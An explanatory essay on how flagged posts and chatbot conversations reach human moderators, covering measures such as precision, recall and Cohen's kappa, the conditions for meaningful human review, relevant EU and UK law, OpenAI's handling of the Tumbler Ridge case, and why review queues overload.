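# Human review of flagged content when there is too much to review

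## How does flagged content reach a person, and what is that person asked to decide?

Content moderation means finding posts, videos, comments and conversations that break an online service's rules or point to some danger, and deciding what to do about them. Large services split this work between software and people. Software, or sometimes another user, flags items that may break a rule or signal danger. A reviewer (social media companies usually say "moderator") then looks at some of the flagged items and decides what happens to them. AI companies review conversations with chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT in much the same way.

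Human review is commonly called having a "human in the loop", which means that a person must take part in a decision before it takes effect or stands. The phrase covers very different arrangements, depending on which items reach the person and what the person must decide about them.

### A post on a social media platform

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes the usual steps. It draws on two years of discussions with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble. The account is simplified, and no single company follows it exactly. Some details will have changed since 2023.

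Suppose someone uploads a video claiming that apricot kernels cure cancer. Software first compares the video with databases of material already known to break the rules, and a match would block publication. This video is new, so it goes live within seconds. At about the same time, a classifier scores the video by estimating how likely it is to belong to a particular category. Viewers can also report the video, normally by choosing the rule they think it breaks from a list. On the larger services, most removals start with software. YouTube reported that 93.7% of its video removals in the first quarter of 2023 started this way.

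What happens next depends on one or more thresholds, scores above which the company wants something done. If the score is very high, the software may take the video down without human review. That is routine for spam but much less so where context matters. At Pinterest in late 2022, fully automated tools made 99% of the removals for spam and 3% of those for self-harm and harmful behaviour. A video with a middling score joins a queue for a reviewer. It often stays up while it waits, though the platform may show it to fewer people. Reviewers do not necessarily see videos in order of arrival. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has disclosed that it weighs how likely an item is to break a rule, how fast it is spreading and how much harm it could do.

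The first reviewer compares the video with the company's rules, often using internal guidelines that contain more definitions, exceptions and examples than the public version. If the video breaks a rule, the reviewer removes it, and the uploader may lose the right to post for a while. Otherwise the video stays up. A reviewer who cannot decide can pass the video to a more experienced colleague or a senior leader, which is known as escalation. Some companies also have specialist teams for particular kinds of harm. The uploader can usually appeal a removal, and a moderator then looks at the video again and either upholds the removal or restores the video. On some services, the person who reported a video can appeal a decision to leave it up.

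Reviewers in this system see only what a classifier or a user has flagged. If both miss the apricot video, it stays up and no employee reviews it. Few services have people check everything before publication, though Ofcom gives Pornhub and Lego's app for children as examples that do.

### A conversation with a chatbot

A private conversation with a chatbot has no audience to report it, so detection relies more on software. OpenAI described its process in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026).

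Suppose a user spends several evenings telling ChatGPT how angry he is with a former manager, and then asks what time the office empties. OpenAI checks messages like these, and what users do, with several automated tools, including classifiers, blocklists, hash-matching (which recognises copies of known files) and reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before they answer). OpenAI does not describe the output of these internal tools, but it offers outside developers a free moderation model, and OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) shows what this kind of tool returns. The developer gets an overall yes-or-no flag, then a separate flag and score for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment, self-harm and graphic violence.

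Once the tools have flagged the angry user, a trained reviewer reads the flagged messages together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in his behaviour over time. OpenAI includes this step because software may detect a worrying signal without identifying the intent behind it. The reviewer can dismiss the case, give it low priority, send it for more detailed human review, or conclude that the user has broken OpenAI's policies or may commit violence. If the violation is serious enough, the user loses his account and any others he holds, but he can appeal. OpenAI says in *Transparency & content moderation* that it may reassess a case based on new information from the user, and that it reverses the penalty if the appeal succeeds.

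A limited number of cases go to a deeper investigation, where staff assess the level of risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not specified a target, a means and a time. OpenAI reported over 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but not the number of conversations behind them (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It has promised a first safety report for early 2027.

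One reason to read this account with some care, besides its coming from the company itself, is that reviewers can't catch what the detection system misses. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at one time looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so the company did not see how many disturbing conversations there were. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI also admitted that some content had escaped blocking because a classifier underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

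OpenAI also has investigators who look for certain abuses, such as scams, without waiting for a flag, and it accepts reports from users. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested the reporting form in September 2025 with an account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, and published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*. Flagged content isn't always read promptly either. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* is about a tiny group that cannot keep up.

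### Measuring the flags and the reviewers

A hypothetical platform can illustrate a few measures that are common in this field. It receives 100,000 posts a day, and 100 of them break a rule.

Prevalence is the share of all items that are real violations, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. That is a realistic order of magnitude. Facebook estimated in 2023 that about 0.08% of content views were of bullying and harassment, though the example here counts posts rather than views. Prevalence can also mean the share of violations within a queue, which is usually far higher because the software has already filtered out most of the harmless material.

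Suppose the platform's classifier scores every post from 0 to 1 and flags those above a threshold of 0.7. It flags 400 posts, and 80 of them are violations. Precision, the share of flagged items that are real violations, is 80 out of 400, or 20%. Recall, the share of all real violations that get flagged, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. If the company raises the threshold to 0.9, the classifier might flag only 100 posts, 60 of them violations, and precision and recall would both be 60%. Reviewers would waste much less time on harmless posts, but 20 more violations a day would go unflagged. Changing the threshold usually trades one kind of error for the other, so the company has to decide which it would rather have.

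A classifier can have high accuracy even when most of its flags are wrong. At the lower threshold, it classifies 99,660 of the 100,000 posts correctly, an accuracy of 99.7%, but four out of five flags are false alarms. Software that never flagged anything would be more accurate, at 99.9%. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy rate of 99.2% for its moderation systems in the first half of 2025, alongside about 27.8 million removals. TikTok may well calculate accuracy differently, but nobody can work out precision or recall from that figure.

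These calculations also depend on knowing which posts break the rule. In practice, the only evidence is a reviewer's decision, and reviewers differ. Inter-rater agreement is how often reviewers independently reach the same decision. If two reviewers judge the same 100 posts, and both remove the same 5, keep the same 85, and disagree on the other 10, their agreement is 90%.

That sounds better than it is. Each of them removed 10 posts in 100, and two people who removed one post in ten at random, without reading a word, would agree on 82% of posts: they would both remove 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both keep 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieved:

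kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each reviewer had removed half of the posts, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. When violations are rare, raw agreement makes reviewers look more consistent than they are. Of the 15 posts that at least one reviewer wanted to remove, both wanted to remove only 5.

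### Three jobs in one queue

A reviewer's decision can serve three purposes at once, and companies do not always say which they intend. It can settle the case, for example by removing a video or letting a user keep his account. It may also be meant to catch the automated system's errors. And it may become a label, a recorded example that the company uses to train a classifier or to measure how well one works. Ofcom describes classifiers learning from content that people have already sorted, and OpenAI used expert annotation in building its moderation model for developers.

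A queue that serves one of these purposes well can serve another badly. Putting the most dangerous and fastest-spreading posts first is a sensible way to decide cases, but it does very little to reveal what the classifier missed. On the invented platform, with the threshold at 0.7, 20 of the 99,600 unflagged posts are violations, and reviewers will never see them if they review only flagged posts. To estimate recall, the company has to give reviewers a sample of unflagged posts as well. A random sample of a thousand would contain, on average, 0.2 violations. Sampling more heavily from posts that scored just under the threshold finds violations with fewer reviews, but any sampling takes reviewers away from posts that are probably doing harm today, and a manager with a backlog will be tempted to drop it.

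If software removes a harmless video and no reviewer checks the removal, the mistake may be discovered only if the uploader appeals. Catching such mistakes then depends on which uploaders are willing to make the effort.

The way review is set up can also make decisions less useful as training labels, in ways that are harder to notice. OpenAI lists one outcome for a flagged conversation as dismissing or deprioritising it because it is low risk or breaks no rule. Combining these does little harm when deciding the case, since neither requires quick action. But a classifier trained on the combined label could not learn from it to tell an innocent conversation from a minor violation. OpenAI may record the difference internally, but its public account does not go into that. Showing reviewers the machine's score involves a similar trade-off. The score can help them find the worrying passage quickly,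 but if they simply go along with it, the classifier is trained on its own output as though a person had confirmed it independently.

### Breaking a rule and being false

For the man who is angry with his former manager, part of the reviewer's task is to predict whether he is likely to hurt someone. The apricot video requires no prediction, but a reviewer could be asked either of two easily confused questions about it.

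One question is whether the video breaks a written rule. Suppose the platform's guidelines forbid promoting apricot kernels as a cancer treatment. The reviewer doesn't need medical training to apply that rule, but does need to know the guidelines and their exceptions, and to understand enough of the language and context to tell a sales pitch from a news report about the craze or a patient's warning. The other question is whether the claim is true, and for that someone has to know the medical evidence or be able to find it and weigh it. This is easy for apricot kernels but may be very hard for a claim about a rare side effect of a new drug, and a reviewer with an excellent record on the platform's rules may not know how to check such a claim. A doctor might judge the drug claim correctly and still misapply the rule.

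Platforms often spare reviewers from having to decide whether a post is true. Ofcom found that services often do not ban misinformation or conspiracy theories as such. A false post comes down if it also breaks another rule, such as one against racial hatred. Otherwise, the platform may leave it alone, show it to fewer people or attach a label with more information. OpenAI's moderation model for developers has thirteen categories, and none of them is misinformation. Where a platform does ban particular false claims, its policy staff can settle the science beforehand and give reviewers a list, so that a reviewer can check a medical claim against the list instead of judging the medicine. When a new claim is not on the list, the reviewer has to judge it unaided or find somebody who can.

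## When does a human check count as real judgement?

A reviewer is "in the loop" if nothing happens to a flagged post until she clicks a button. The company's records show a human decision whether she looked up the evidence on an unfamiliar medical claim or accepted the software's suggestion after four seconds because 600 more posts were waiting.

Much of the writing on human oversight does not separate these cases. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on large language models and found that authors invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule the machine. A useful standard for human review has to specify all three.

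### Five conditions

*Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026) reviews the research on moderation decisions that people and software make together, and identifies 14 factors that influence whether the human involvement is meaningful. Wolfgang Schulz, a research director at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, where Mahlow is also a researcher, says in HIIG's *Human in the Loop?* that a person's effect depends on many things, including their qualifications, their ability to influence the machine's process, and liability rules.

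*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same project, shows such influences at work inside organisations. It examined how German banks decide on consumer loans. The researchers held a roundtable with 13 experts, interviewed 19 more people in banking and related fields, and listed 14 factors that affect the employees closest to the decision, seven about the people and seven about the technology. This list is separate from the 14 factors in Mahlow's later review of moderation.

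Most of the bank factors concern what the person deciding can see, knows, is free to think or has the power to do. Time is not on the list as a factor of its own. HIIG does name it elsewhere among the influences on a final decision, and a yardstick for moderation could hardly leave it out. That makes five conditions:

| Condition | What the reviewer can do | Related factors in the lending study |
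|---|---|---|
| Time | Read the item and its context, and think, before deciding | None |
| Information | See the facts on which the decision turns | Contact with the applicant; quality of the data; transparency and interface design; complexity of the decision |
| Competence | Apply the rules, understand the subject and recognise the software's limits | Understanding of the scoring system; experience; the system's architecture |
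| Independence | Reach a different answer from the machine's | Understanding of one's own role; incentives; the organisation's attitude to mistakes |
| Authority | Change the outcome | Freedom to decide; special cases and escalation |

The two remaining factors, supervision of the system and the handling of its errors, have more to do with whether the bank improves its software afterwards.

The lending study shows how the conditions depend on each other. The banks' software rates each application green, red or yellow. Green means the front-desk employee should generally approve the loan, and red means she should reject it. Yellow means the software has no clear answer, so a risk analyst reviews the application using additional criteria, largely free of the software's recommendation.

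One adviser described a couple applying for a loan in which the man had accepted a severance payment because he was about to retire. The payment would easily last until his pension started in ten months, but the software registered only that he had no income. An employee who knew about the payment and had permission to overrule the software could approve the loan. An employee who saw only the software's form would have had no reason to overrule it, and one who knew the facts but had to follow the recommendation could not have approved the loan.

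Competence includes knowing what kind of system produced the advice. Züger and colleagues found that employees who worked closely with the lending software called it AI, although managers explained that it followed fixed rules. Some people directly involved in lending significantly overestimated what the software could do, which makes it harder to know when to doubt its output. Similarly, a moderator who does not know that a classifier is less reliable on sarcasm or regional slang will find it harder to know when to doubt its flags.

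Independence is the hardest of the five to observe from outside, because reviewers who judge carefully and reviewers who choose at random can overturn the same share of recommendations. Suppose software recommends removing 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly. Reviewers who restored exactly those 50 would have an overturn rate of 5%. Reviewers who restored 50 posts at random would have the same rate, but on average they would catch only 2.5 of the mistakes (50 × 0.05) and put 47.5 real violations back online. A rate of zero could mean that the software made no mistakes or that the reviewers accepted every recommendation. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, avoid this difficulty by using cases where the researchers already know the right answer.

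A reviewer who can disagree with the machine may still have good reasons not to. Züger and colleagues point to bonuses and to the way a bank treats mistakes. An employee who expects trouble for her own wrong decisions, but none for following the software, will probably follow it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) treats suitable intentions as a separate requirement, alongside self-control, power over the system and access to the relevant facts.

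Harder cases take more time to judge well. According to HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025), the cases left for people after automated filtering are often the most complex and distressing. Software that halves the number of posts in a queue may therefore reduce the work by much less than half.

Most of the conditions seem to have held when Meta reviewed a video from Pakistan. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) describes how a politician addressing parliament in May 2023 called for the "hanging" of public officials, himself included. Meta's software flagged the video 45 times as possible incitement. Two reviewers then reached opposite decisions, and policy and subject experts concluded that the video broke no rule. The Oversight Board, a semi-external body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, agreed with them. So the people involved had expert help on the political context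 and left the video up despite the 45 flags. Few posts get this much attention, and users had shared this one about 20,000 times.

Bank lending is an imperfect guide to moderation because a loan officer, unlike a moderator, can ask the customer a question and normally handles an application filled in for the purpose. The interviews show which conditions people in the trade consider important, but they do not measure how much each one improves decisions. The five conditions are therefore an unweighted checklist, though having a lot of one cannot make up for lacking another entirely. An hour with the apricot-kernel video achieves nothing if the reviewer cannot change the outcome, and a reviewer with full power to change it still needs to know that apricot kernels do not cure cancer, or to have a rule that settles the matter.

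### What the law asks for

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, regulates moderation directly. As Vargas Penagos explains, it requires a person to take part at the appeal stage, but not in the original decision to remove a post. Platforms must let users contest decisions free of charge for six months. Under Article 20(6), they must decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. This addresses competence and, to some extent, independence.

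Experts differ over how much human work the article requires. Kettemann, Mosene and colleagues treat it as requiring human review of every appeal in *Strengthening Trust* (2025), a voluntary code of conduct for moderation. In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Griffin and Stallman favour systematic oversight by knowledgeable staff, who would also help to improve the software, over large numbers of people checking individual decisions. The word "supervision" allows Griffin and Stallman's reading. A platform that followed it could have excellent staff and still give many individual appeals no close human attention.

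Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving an automated score from SCHUFA, and the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Züger and colleagues take this to mean that a process still counts as automated if a person merely accepts the machine's recommendation. The ruling comes close to legally requiring reviewers to judge independently, but it gives no practical test for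 whether a reviewer who agreed with the machine actually considered the case.

Vargas Penagos argues that Article 22 covers moderation too, because users' posts are personal data and a removal or suspension affects their contract with the platform. But the article allows exceptions where another law authorises automated decisions and provides suitable safeguards, and Vargas Penagos considers the DSA such a law. Platforms can therefore keep removing posts without human involvement, as long as they provide the safeguards.

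Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the provision closest to the full yardstick. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so none of this applies to it, although the European Commission can extend the list. Chaturvedi and colleagues say the high-risk duties have applied since 2 August 2026, the date in the original Act. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so anyone relying on Article 14 for another kind of system should check which date applies.

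The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK GDPR so that a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation what does and does not qualify. The rules cover only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, so they could apply to some moderation decisions, such as closing an account that someone depends on for income, but are unlikely to apply to removing a single trivial comment.

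None of these four provisions sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum caseload. For terrorist content, EU law instead sets a maximum time, normally giving platforms one hour to remove the material after an order from the authorities. Enarsson (2025), in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?*, concludes that the EU's rules in effect require a mix of automation and human oversight. The law largely leaves companies to decide how much of each to use. Stenzel and Kettemann (2026), in *Better Together*, criticise the DSA for failing to recognise how people and software jointly produce moderation decisions.

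As worded, Article 20(6) would allow a platform to give one well-qualified employee 2,000 complaints a day. However, the DSA also requires platforms to handle complaints diligently. Vargas Penagos reads this as a duty that varies with a company's size and resources and affects the training and powers it should give its moderators. A regulator could use that duty to challenge an absurd caseload, but would have to argue from a general standard rather than a numerical limit.

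### Can a human check make things worse?

Requiring a human check may do harm if the check can satisfy the law without meeting the five conditions. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), based on a survey of 41 policies. Governments often permit a controversial algorithm on the condition that a person oversees it. Green argues that the available evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies expect of them. The requirement then gives little protection but still makes the algorithm acceptable. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's supplier can both blame the person who was supposed to catch it. Green would instead require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, with a public review of both before adoption.

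In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, describes human operators who take the blame when a complex system fails, even though they had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the operator takes the damage and the technology is protected. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control of the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them hides how automation had left them poorly prepared to take over.

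A moderator could easily be held responsible for a decision she has little control over. Her name is on it, but other people chose the threshold, the size of the queue and what the screen would show her. Wagner raises the same problem for automated decisions generally in *Liable, but Not in Control?*. Züger and colleagues cite that work for a related legal point, that a company may escape the restrictions on fully automated decisions by adding a person to the process, whether or not that person can influence anything. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against "scapegoating" people for failures that are often outside their control.

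Green was writing about governments, and part of the argument is weaker for social media. A platform does not need to promise a human check to get permission for automated removals, because the DSA already allows them. The worry about false reassurance applies more strongly. When a company announces that trained people review the most serious cases, the public can't tell how much time the reviewers have, what they see or whether anyone listens to them.

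Catching errors is only one reason to have a human reviewer. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, three American law professors, distinguish nine roles that a human in the loop can play, including giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, slowing a process down and being answerable for the outcome. A user who has lost an account can explain to a reviewer that the offending post was a joke or a quotation, and ask for a reason if the reviewer still won't restore the account. Written reasons also give a court or an appeal body something to examine.

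There is some evidence that human reviewers also prevent errors. According to Vargas Penagos's summary of the European Commission's impact assessment for the DSA, wrongful removals and appeals both increased during the COVID-19 pandemic, when platforms had fewer moderators at work and relied more on software. The comparison is rough, since the pandemic also changed what people were posting, but it suggests that ordinary, imperfect human review had been stopping some mistakes.

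The case for contestability and accountability is persuasive only if the reviewer can act on the complaint. If an employee has to confirm the software's answer, an appeal gives the user someone to complain to but no chance of a different decision. Kettemann and colleagues try to keep human accountability without creating a scapegoat. Their code provides for training, a way for people to override the software, and a procedure that settles who may intervene and how the company records it. It also makes the organisation as a whole, rather than individual employees, responsible for a fair and functional system. This seems the right division of responsibility, though the code is voluntary and a company can ignore it. Green's demand for evidence is compatible with this approach. A company could keep the appeal reviewer for the user's sake and still have to show that she catches errors before anyone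 relies on her to do so.

### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed the conversations, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian authorities, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI banned the account, but the managers decided not to contact the authorities.

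On 10 February 2026, a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed eight people and injured about 25. The police found the user, who was 18, dead at the scene and identified her as the suspect. OpenAI then contacted the police about her account. By 21 February, news outlets had reported the earlier ban, for example in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

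Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. O'Leary (2026) wrote that, based on what the company could see in June, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. She also stressed that OpenAI has to protect the privacy of the great majority of users, who do nothing wrong.

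This account received a lot of attention by the standards of content moderation. The code by Kettemann and colleagues requires human evaluation of threats of violence and announcements of mass shootings, and OpenAI had people evaluate these conversations. Nothing public suggests that they had to rush because of a backlog. They also seem to have judged independently of the software, which had flagged the conversations but did not decide how to respond, and they disagreed with one another.

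The reviewers had incomplete information. The suspect had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on Roblox, a gaming platform, and a reviewer reading ChatGPT conversations would not see that. OpenAI discovered her second ChatGPT account only after her name became public. O'Leary does not say when the suspect opened it, so it may not have existed in June. The reviewers' competence is harder to assess. O'Leary writes that mental health and behavioural experts "now help us assess difficult cases", which suggests they had a smaller role at the time, or none.

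The review could end in a ban, but the employees who wanted to call the police had to persuade their managers. A company may have good reasons for this arrangement, because reporting somebody's private conversations to the police can do harm if the suspicion is wrong. But it meant that some of the people who had considered the case and found it alarming could only give advice.

The criteria for a referral mattered at least as much as who applied them. A reviewer can be seriously worried about a user and still conclude, correctly, that the conversations contain no sign of an imminent attack. If the rule requires such a sign, another hour of reading will only make her more confident that the case does not meet it. The five conditions cover whether a person can exercise judgement under a rule, so meeting them does not fix a rule with the wrong criteria.

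OpenAI loosened its criteria after this decision, so they no longer require a stated target, means and time. O'Leary says that under the new criteria OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the software that looks for violence. She says the work with outside experts on the criteria began "several months" before the letter, and so before the shooting. She does not mention any new review of accounts that OpenAI banned under the old criteria.

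The case shows that people can give a flagged conversation time and attention, argue about it, and still reach a decision that the company would now make differently. It doesn't prove that the employees who wanted to call the police were better judges than the managers. To establish that, we would need to know how many other users had written similar things that summer and harmed nobody, and whether the same employees would have reported them too. A referral also might not have prevented the attack.

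A right of appeal would not have helped either. The DSA's complaint procedure is for platforms that distribute users' content to the public, so it fits a private chat poorly. The GDPR protects the person a company makes a decision about, in this case the user, who had no reason to complain that OpenAI had failed to report her. The people in danger did not know there was a decision to contest. They depended entirely on OpenAI's criteria and on the people applying them. Looser criteria mean that more conversations need the careful reading this one received.

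## Why do reviewers get more items than they can read closely?

The number of conversations that need careful reading depends only partly on the number of dangerous users, because even good software wrongly flags a small share of harmless conversations. Harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so these false alarms can easily take up most of a reviewer's day.

### Rare violations and false alarms

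The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot company handles 10 million chats a day, and 1,000 of them seriously break its rules, a prevalence of 0.01%. Its classifier has a recall of 90%, so it flags 900 of the 1,000. Its false-positive rate is 0.5%, so it also wrongly flags one in 200 of the chats that break no rule.

A classifier that wrongly flags only one in 200 harmless chats still produces 49,995 false alarms a day if there are 9,999,000 harmless chats. With the 900 real violations it also flags, reviewers receive 50,895 chats a day. Precision is 900 ÷ 50,895, or 1.8%, so a reviewer reads about 56 harmless chats for every real violation.

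At one minute each, the flagged chats take 848 hours to read. If a reviewer manages six hours of reading in a shift, the company needs about 141 reviewers on duty every day. With reviewers working five days a week, it must employ nearly 200, not counting cover for illness and holidays.

A minute is also too short for some chats. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word conversation takes 20 minutes to read. If one flagged chat in ten is that long, the daily reading time rises from 848 hours to about 2,460. Long conversations are often the ones that most need reading because a message that looks harmless alone may look worrying as part of a pattern within or across conversations, as OpenAI points out.

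The company can cut the load by raising the threshold. Suppose recall then falls to 70% and the false-positive rate to 0.05%. The classifier now flags 700 violations and about 5,000 harmless chats, which take 95 hours to read at a minute each. Sixteen reviewers could do that, but the company now misses 300 violations a day instead of 100. The looser threshold finds those other 200 violations, but each takes nearly four hours of extra reading. That is well worth doing to discover a planned attack, but not to discover an insult.

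Precision depends on three quantities:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

When violations are this rare, better recall hardly improves precision. If a classifier caught all 1,000 violations with the same false-positive rate, its precision would still be only 2%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless chats, for half of the flags to be real violations at 90% recall.

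A service with many users can also produce more flags than reviewers can read closely, even if the software flags only a small share of users. More than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If software flagged one user in 10,000 each week (again an invented rate), reviewers would have 90,000 accounts to look at. Spending twenty minutes on each would take 30,000 hours, which is a 40-hour week for 750 people.

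Companies also give reviewers more to read when they start looking for more kinds of danger. Khaleej Times reported that OpenAI did not always search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Searching for these signs lets the company find people it used to miss, but it also produces new false alarms from songwriters, worried parents and people using a figure of speech.

### How a queue behaves near its capacity

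A company might hire enough reviewers to handle the average number of flags and still have long delays. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why. Its simplest model with random arrivals is M/M/1. The Ms stand for "memoryless". The time since the last item arrived does not help predict when the next will come, and the time already spent on an item does not help predict when its review will end. The 1 means there is a single server, here the review team treated as one fast reviewer.

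Suppose the team can review 100 items an hour. In this model, the average delay in hours, from the arrival of an item to the decision on it, is

average delay = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

| Arrivals per hour | Average delay | Average number of items waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 minutes | 1 |
| 90 | 6 minutes | 9 |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 19 |
| 99 | 1 hour | 99 |
| 100 or more | No stable average | The backlog grows without limit |

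Going from 90 to 99 arrivals an hour increases the work by 10% but makes the average delay ten times as long, because reviewers can't save up idle time. If nothing arrives for five minutes, they can't use that time later when 20 items arrive together. At 90 arrivals an hour, the team has enough spare capacity to recover quickly from such a bunch, but at 99 it has almost none.

Some items also wait much longer than the average. When 99 items arrive an hour and the team takes them in order, about 5% of them wait more than three hours for a decision. That is nearly 120 items a day, even though the team is keeping up with its work by any weekly count.

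A manager can easily shorten these delays by having reviewers work faster. Reviewing 100 items an hour means spending an average of 36 seconds on each. If the team cut that to 33 seconds, it could review 109 an hour, and the average delay with 99 arrivals an hour would fall from an hour to about six minutes. Three seconds seems like little to lose, and the shorter delay is easy to measure. It is much harder to measure what reviewers might have noticed in that time, so reviewers with a busy queue are nearly always under pressure to decide faster.

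Real queues differ from the model in ways that mostly make backlogs worse. Flags do not arrive independently, because a shooting, an election or a viral video makes thousands of people post about the same thing at once. If arrivals jump to 200 an hour for four hours, a team that can review 100 an hour falls 400 items behind. When arrivals return to 90, the team clears only ten items of the backlog an hour, so it needs 40 hours to catch up.

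If 110 items keep arriving every hour, the team falls 240 items further behind each day, so the company eventually acts. It can hire people, raise the threshold, close old cases unread, let software decide some of them, or tell reviewers to hurry. Outsiders can't see most of these changes, so a short queue may mean that a company has plenty of reviewers or that it has reduced what they review.

### When a correct decision comes too late

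Suppose a false cancer video attracts half of its remaining views in every six hours it stays up. Removing it after six hours prevents half of the views, while removing it after 24 hours prevents only a sixteenth, or about 6%. The platform would record a correct removal in both cases, so a measure of reviewers' accuracy would not reflect the difference.

A decision about a threat of violence may suddenly lose all its value. If a user writes at eleven in the evening that he will attack someone in the morning, even a perfect assessment at noon the next day comes too late to help the victim. After the first review, the case may also need a deeper investigation and then a decision to contact the police, who need time to find the person. Speeding up the first review helps little if the case then waits a day in another queue.

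Late decisions still have some uses. Banning an account after an attack may stop its owner from planning another, and a user whose account the company wrongly suspended will want it back even after a week. A late decision also works well as a label for training a classifier. But delay can also harm innocent users. If a post about a polling station is wrongly removed, restoring it the day after the election corrects the record too late to help voters.

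Software can act without waiting for a person. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that it might temporarily pause accounts after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). This removes the delay for one kind of response, but it also means that false alarms affect users directly. If the invented classifier above ended every chat it flagged at its looser threshold, it would cut off 49,995 harmless chats a day. Ending a chat also does not warn anyone who may be in danger, so those cases still go into a queue for a person to review.

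### Nineteen seconds per item

Tania Chatterjee, a doctoral student at the University of Queensland and the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, interviewed social media moderators in India and watched some of them work by screen-sharing. The moderators' employers routinely gave them about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025).

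A moderator who reviews 1,500 items in eight hours without a break has about 19 seconds for each. Chatterjee gives a range of 15 to 20 seconds. At 15 seconds each, the items take six and a quarter hours, which leaves time for breaks. In 15 to 20 seconds, the moderator has to look at the item, work out its context, remember which of the platform's extensive guidelines applies and record a decision. Much of the work was outsourced, and the items came from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East, so moderators often had to work out the context of items from another continent.

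Nineteen seconds is plenty for a comment that repeats the same link 40 times. A moderator can also save time on easy items and spend it on hard ones, but the hard ones still get little time. If 1,200 of the 1,500 items are easy and take 10 seconds each, the remaining 300 get 56 seconds each. That is less than the minute allowed in the chatbot example. Many videos last longer than 56 seconds, and the moderator would have no time to look anything up.

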